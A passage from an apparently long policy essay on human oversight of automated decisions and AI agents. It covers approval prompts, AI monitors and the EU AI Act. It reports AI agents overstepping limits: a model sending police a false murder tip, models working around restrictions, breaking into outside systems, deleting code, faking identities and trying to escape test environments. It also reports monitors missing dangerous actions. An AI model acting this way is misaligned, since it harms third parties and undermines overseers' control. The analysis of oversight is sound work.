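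Published figures can also turn into quotas. If a company promises to reverse at least 3 per cent of decisions, its reviewers can reverse the 30 least important in every 1,000 and confirm the rest unread. The British nuclear industry has a comparable problem with its safety cases, the documents that explain how a site controls its risks. In March the UK government complained that these had become too detailed, and said it wanted to stop consultancies from writing them to tick boxes for regulators. Publishing reversal rates without setting a target would reduce the temptation to reverse decisions just to meet a quota. A regulator could also publish how many planted errors each company's reviewers caught, which is harder to fake as long as the reviewers can't recognise the planted files.

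A **minimum review time** prevents cuts that keep a reviewer on every decision but leave no time to think. Even a two-minute minimum would have ruled out Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds. A long minimum, like a floor, can waste reviewers' time. If a lender must spend twenty minutes on each of 1,500 requests a year, but 500 of them need only two, it wastes 150 hours. Reviewers might also leave a file open while doing something else.

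The law could instead set a low minimum review time for each file and a higher average across all files, so that time saved on easy cases would go to hard ones. For now, regulators would largely have to guess both numbers, because nobody appears to have tested how much difference the extra time makes.

### Lawsuits and expiry dates

A **private right to sue** shifts some of the applicant's loss to the deployer and keeps enforcement from depending on one thinly staffed office. In the earlier example, better reviewers were worth paying for only if the lender expected to lose at least another $267 on each wrong refusal. If one in twenty wrongly refused applicants sued and won, awards of about $5,300 would create that expected loss. Lawyers would rarely take a case over an actual loss of $500, so the law would need to set fixed damages or allow group claims.

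Lawsuits have a mixed record. They helped end Robodebt and Michigan's automated accusations, and Groff's case partly repaired the standard for religious accommodation. But Americans could already sue credit bureaus, and the bureaus' investigations remained poor. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and companies may settle weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them. A private right to sue isn't essential if a regulator enforces the rule well. Injured workers can't sue for breach of the general duties in Britain's 1974 act, but employers who breach those duties commit a crime.

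**Expiry dates on waivers** keep a temporary saving from becoming permanent by default. American agencies must recertify their waivers of AI safeguards every year. Critics say the Department of Homeland Security's power to waive its own rules has no such limit. Renewal takes staff time, and an official with a hundred waivers to renew may approve them all without reading them. There is no evidence yet on whether annual renewal has preserved any human review.

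The law also has to specify what happens if nobody acts in time. Officials often miss deadlines, even their own. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that some of the British government's clarifications, including on its definitions of nuclear risk, were more than 90 days late. A similar delay in reviewing a waiver would let an agency keep saving money on human review, unless the waiver lapses automatically. In that case, the agency has to resume human review until an official justifies stopping it again.

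## What does the record predict for human oversight of AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, whereas the lender's software in the earlier examples makes one decision about an applicant. An agent repairing a firm's payment page might read two hundred files, run tests, change the code and restart a server. Any one of those steps could do harm, and several steps that each look harmless could do harm in combination. A duty to review the agent's work therefore leaves open whether a person should check every step, the plan or the finished page.

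### A thousand actions a day

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends one minute reviewing each, the review takes almost 17 hours, or about two full-time jobs for one agent. The agent also has to wait for each decision. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a product announcement from the AI company Anthropic, says the drawback of approving each step is that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

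Checking only a flagged 2 per cent takes 20 minutes. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 actions would do harm, and software flags 8 of those along with 12 harmless ones. If the reviewer recognises 60 per cent of the harmful actions she sees, then

overall detection rate = share of harmful actions flagged × reviewer's detection rate = 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent.

A reviewer who kept up her 60 per cent detection rate through all 1,000 actions would stop six harmful ones, compared with about five if she reviewed only the flagged queue. But hardly anyone could concentrate for the 17 hours that would take. If her detection rate fell below 48 per cent, she would stop more harmful actions by spending 20 minutes on the flagged queue. Harmful actions should also be easier to spot there, because they make up 40 per cent of the flagged queue and only 1 per cent of the full one, and people tend to miss errors that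 rarely appear.

The weakness is that nobody looks at the two harmful actions the software didn't flag, so the firm has no record of having missed them. The reviewer could also check 20 random unflagged actions a day, which would double her daily work to 40 minutes. She would find a missed harmful action about once every 25 working days.

A one-minute check is worth much more for some actions than for others. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, each check costs $1. If one action in a hundred is harmful and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the harmful ones, a check is worth making when a harmful action would cost more than about $167. Few bad edits to a draft would cost that much, but deleting a customer database would cost far more.

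### What people do with approval prompts

The best public data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from about March 2026, reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It may have risen because the models improved, users became less careful or the counting method changed.

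Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a practice environment, without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the commands past its "auto mode", in which an AI model checks each action in the user's place. The company published enough figures to work out all four combinations:

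| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| AI check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the AI check caught 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Adding a tester to the AI check would have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053.

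This test used planted errors, and hardly anyone has such evidence for credit, benefits or content moderation. It also shows that a rejection rate is a poor measure of how often users catch dangerous commands. If real users caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent and rejected nothing else, 22 per cent of all commands would have to be dangerous to produce the users' 3 per cent rejection rate (0.03 ÷ 0.136). That is hard to believe, so most rejections probably have other reasons, such as a user wanting the job done differently.

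Anthropic was arguing for its own product change, and the comparison favours the AI check in some ways. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and the company's stated benchmark was "an average user clicking through prompts" rather than a careful reviewer. An earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 28 per cent. Anthropic warned in the engineering post that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

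Evidence from real sessions agrees with the test result but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

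Other developers don't seem to have published approval rates, though OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automated approval mode, called Auto-review. Outside firms have tested these checks, though at Anthropic's request. In a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the share of simulated attacks that got past Claude Code's check fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. There is no similar independent study of how well people review agents' actions in their own work.

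### From approving to watching

A user who stops approving each step may still be supervising. A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they tend to let it run and step in only when needed. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a post on an investment professionals' forum, reproduces the study's main findings.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share passes 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, an online collection of research summaries. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. For example, an experienced user might let the agent run its tests without approval, then stop it when it opens the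 wrong file.

On this reading, people have moved their attention to where it does more good, so oversight hasn't eroded. The test results make this more plausible, because approving fifty prompts in a row was poor protection to begin with, and people lose little by giving up a check that catches 5 per cent of dangers.

But the figures don't establish that users' monitoring is effective. The Decoder emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and an increase of four turns in a hundred is small. Users may interrupt because they noticed a danger, changed their mind or got bored. Anthropic also cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the default settings as they get to know the product.

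Oversight also depends on how long the agent runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch. In the very longest turns, the time Claude worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong. To find out whether watching prevents harm, a researcher would have to plant harmful actions in long sessions and count how many the user stopped in time.

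### When the task takes a person three days

Agents can take on much longer jobs than they could when many of these habits formed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks.

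Suppose checking a finished piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it. A one-hour task needs six minutes of review, and a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours. Both checks are equally good value, but the second costs enough to appear in a budget. Skipping it would be a bad idea at present, because a model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99 per cent success, which is closer to what a firm would want before it stopped checking. Measuring that would take many more tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

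Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that ordinary work is much messier than these tests. He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, people will have to step in more often than the benchmark suggests for some years, and review will shrink more slowly.

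### A duty to oversee, and a model that stops

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to a degree that matches its risks and autonomy. It doesn't require a person to approve each action. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

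For an agent that screens job applicants, this wording can support arguments for either more or less human oversight. More autonomy calls for more oversight, so a deployer can't argue that an agent needs less supervision simply because it does more by itself. But "proportionate" lets the deployer argue that 17 hours a day is too much, and an AI monitor with a trained employee beside a stop button might satisfy the article. A coding agent at an ordinary software firm usually won't be high-risk.

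The article does set one fixed minimum for human review. When a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can drop the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies therefore have sixteen more months to form habits in using hiring and lending agents before the oversight duty applies.

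Microsoft has tried to build the priority of human control into how its AI agents behave. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) ranks human control above finishing a task and states that a model should fail at its task rather than work around the rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) quotes the guiding idea that "people matter more than AI".

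Under Article 14, a deployer can weigh an hour of an employee's time against a small risk, but if human control ranks first, a model that needs permission has to stop however expensive the delay. Each stop also creates work for a person, and a customer who gets forty questions a day may answer them as carelessly as Claude Code's users answered theirs. Microsoft's draft isn't law, and the company can change it. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how models trained on it behave.

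### A false tip that nobody saw

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. It was in an automated test, inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

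The police site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on a Wednesday in October, 81 days later. The police criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Almost anyone asked whether to send that message would have refused in a few seconds, so better training for reviewers would have changed nothing. Nobody was reviewing that action, and the written instructions didn't cover it.

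The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. In most of them, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, behaviour that Microsoft's draft forbids. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

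The company responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring "reliably catch[es] behaviors like these". A deployer that can't afford to review what an agent does can still limit what the agent can do. The credit bureaus hardly had that option, because they couldn't stop receiving disputes.

### Approval of single actions will shrink first

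This is already happening with coding agents. From 14 August, Anthropic made the AI check the default in Claude Code for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Before these changes, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve commands in advance.

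The older cases suggest why organizations cut review of individual actions first. Australia and Michigan both dropped the officer who looked at each accusation because that step took most of the staff hours. Reviewing plans and finished work prevents more harm for the time spent. If an agent's 1,000 actions belong to five plans, and a person spends ten minutes on each plan, the review takes 50 minutes. Some companies have already moved the human check to the end. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs agents overnight and has them return finished changes by morning for review.

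Large organisations will be the better test, because Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for enterprise customers, whose administrators can pin a different default. The prediction would be wrong if, at the end of 2027, people still approved as large a share of agents' routine actions as they do now. It would also be wrong if people stopped reading both the plans and the finished work before they stopped approving single steps.

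### AI monitors will replace human reviewers

Most of TikTok's removals in the EU already involve no human review, and AI agents produce far more material than a person can read. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A person spending one minute on each would need about 8 million hours. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken about 77 people working full time for a year.

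The search also shows that monitoring can miss an incident when it leaves out relevant transcripts. An earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had left out the set containing an incident from January, which stayed hidden until August. Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for METR. The wider search found nothing else of similar severity.

People will probably continue to review the cases that monitors escalate to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. In Claude Code, the AI check returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users know what they have agreed to, which is a good reason to leave some of these decisions to them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the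 danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

Law could stop monitors from replacing human reviewers in some fields. Colorado's ban on automated help in human reviews, for example, would do so for lenders. Elsewhere, the prediction would be wrong if companies with many agents reported as many hours of human review per thousand actions in 2028 as they do today. One likely reason for that result would be a test in which careful people, with enough time, caught many dangers that monitors had missed.

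### Custom will set what counts as reasonable

This prediction has less evidence behind it than the other two, because no court seems to have decided how much human review of an agent is reasonable. But developers already compare their checks with what people customarily do. Anthropic asked whether its check was at least as safe as an average user. That is a sensible question for a company choosing a default, but it would set a very low legal standard, since the testers who stood in for that user approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands.

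The delay to Article 14 makes common practice more important. By the time a regulator asks what oversight is proportionate for an AI hiring agent, most employers that use one will have run it for a year or more, and their lawyers will point to what other employers do. Lenders in Colorado made that kind of argument before the rules there were final.

Custom could also raise the standard. If nearly every firm runs an AI check that stops most dangerous commands, a firm that runs agents without any check will look like the tug owner without a radio. Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code users for the check, which makes leaving it off harder to excuse.

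A series of decisions like Judge Hand's in that case would refute the prediction. Courts or regulators would have to hold deployers liable for harm caused by agents running on the usual settings, and base the required level of review on measured errors and costs. One such ruling would cast doubt on the prediction, and several in different jurisdictions would show that custom did not determine how much review was required.

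### Where agents differ from loan refusals

The lender in the cost model had little reason to pay for review because the applicant bore most of the loss. **An agent's errors often harm the company that deployed it.** Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. In a third case, an AI check stopped a mass shutdown that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A company that bears these losses will want some review whatever the law requires, so written cost limits should matter less.

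Self-interest doesn't guarantee care, though. Some people switched off their permission prompts even though they were risking their own code. The employee who saves an hour by skipping review may not be the one who has to rebuild the database, and some errors harm strangers, as the false tip did.

Review on request is weaker when an action can't be undone. The Denver applicant could still get her loan a few weeks late, but nobody can unsend a message or recover data that has no backup. Liu and Gold, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, describe a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people. Correcting the record afterwards doesn't restore the time or trust those people lost.

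A person has to review actions like these before they happen, which is practical if there are few of them. If 5 of the 1,000 daily actions were irreversible and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, she would need 25 minutes a day. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The first prediction therefore applies to routine steps. If firms also stopped requiring human approval for irreversible ones, that would be much stronger evidence that oversight was weakening.

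In credit, benefits and content moderation, most corrections started with a complaint. With agents, the people affected may not complain, because they may not notice that anything happened. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Claude entered three companies' systems in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, and that two of the companies hadn't noticed. The Philadelphia police didn't notice either. A deployer that counted complaints would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

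But agents usually leave a complete log of their actions, unlike a hurried loan officer. Anthropic could go back over months of its models' actions and find an incident that no victim had reported. An outside auditor with similar logs could do this for any deployer, without waiting for a scandal as Michigan did.

**AI help may also make review much cheaper.** If a monitor cuts a day's checking from 17 hours to 20 minutes, a firm can hardly claim that review costs too much. It could probably also pay a reviewer to spend another 20 minutes on a random sample of the rest, which would show whether the monitor had started to miss things.
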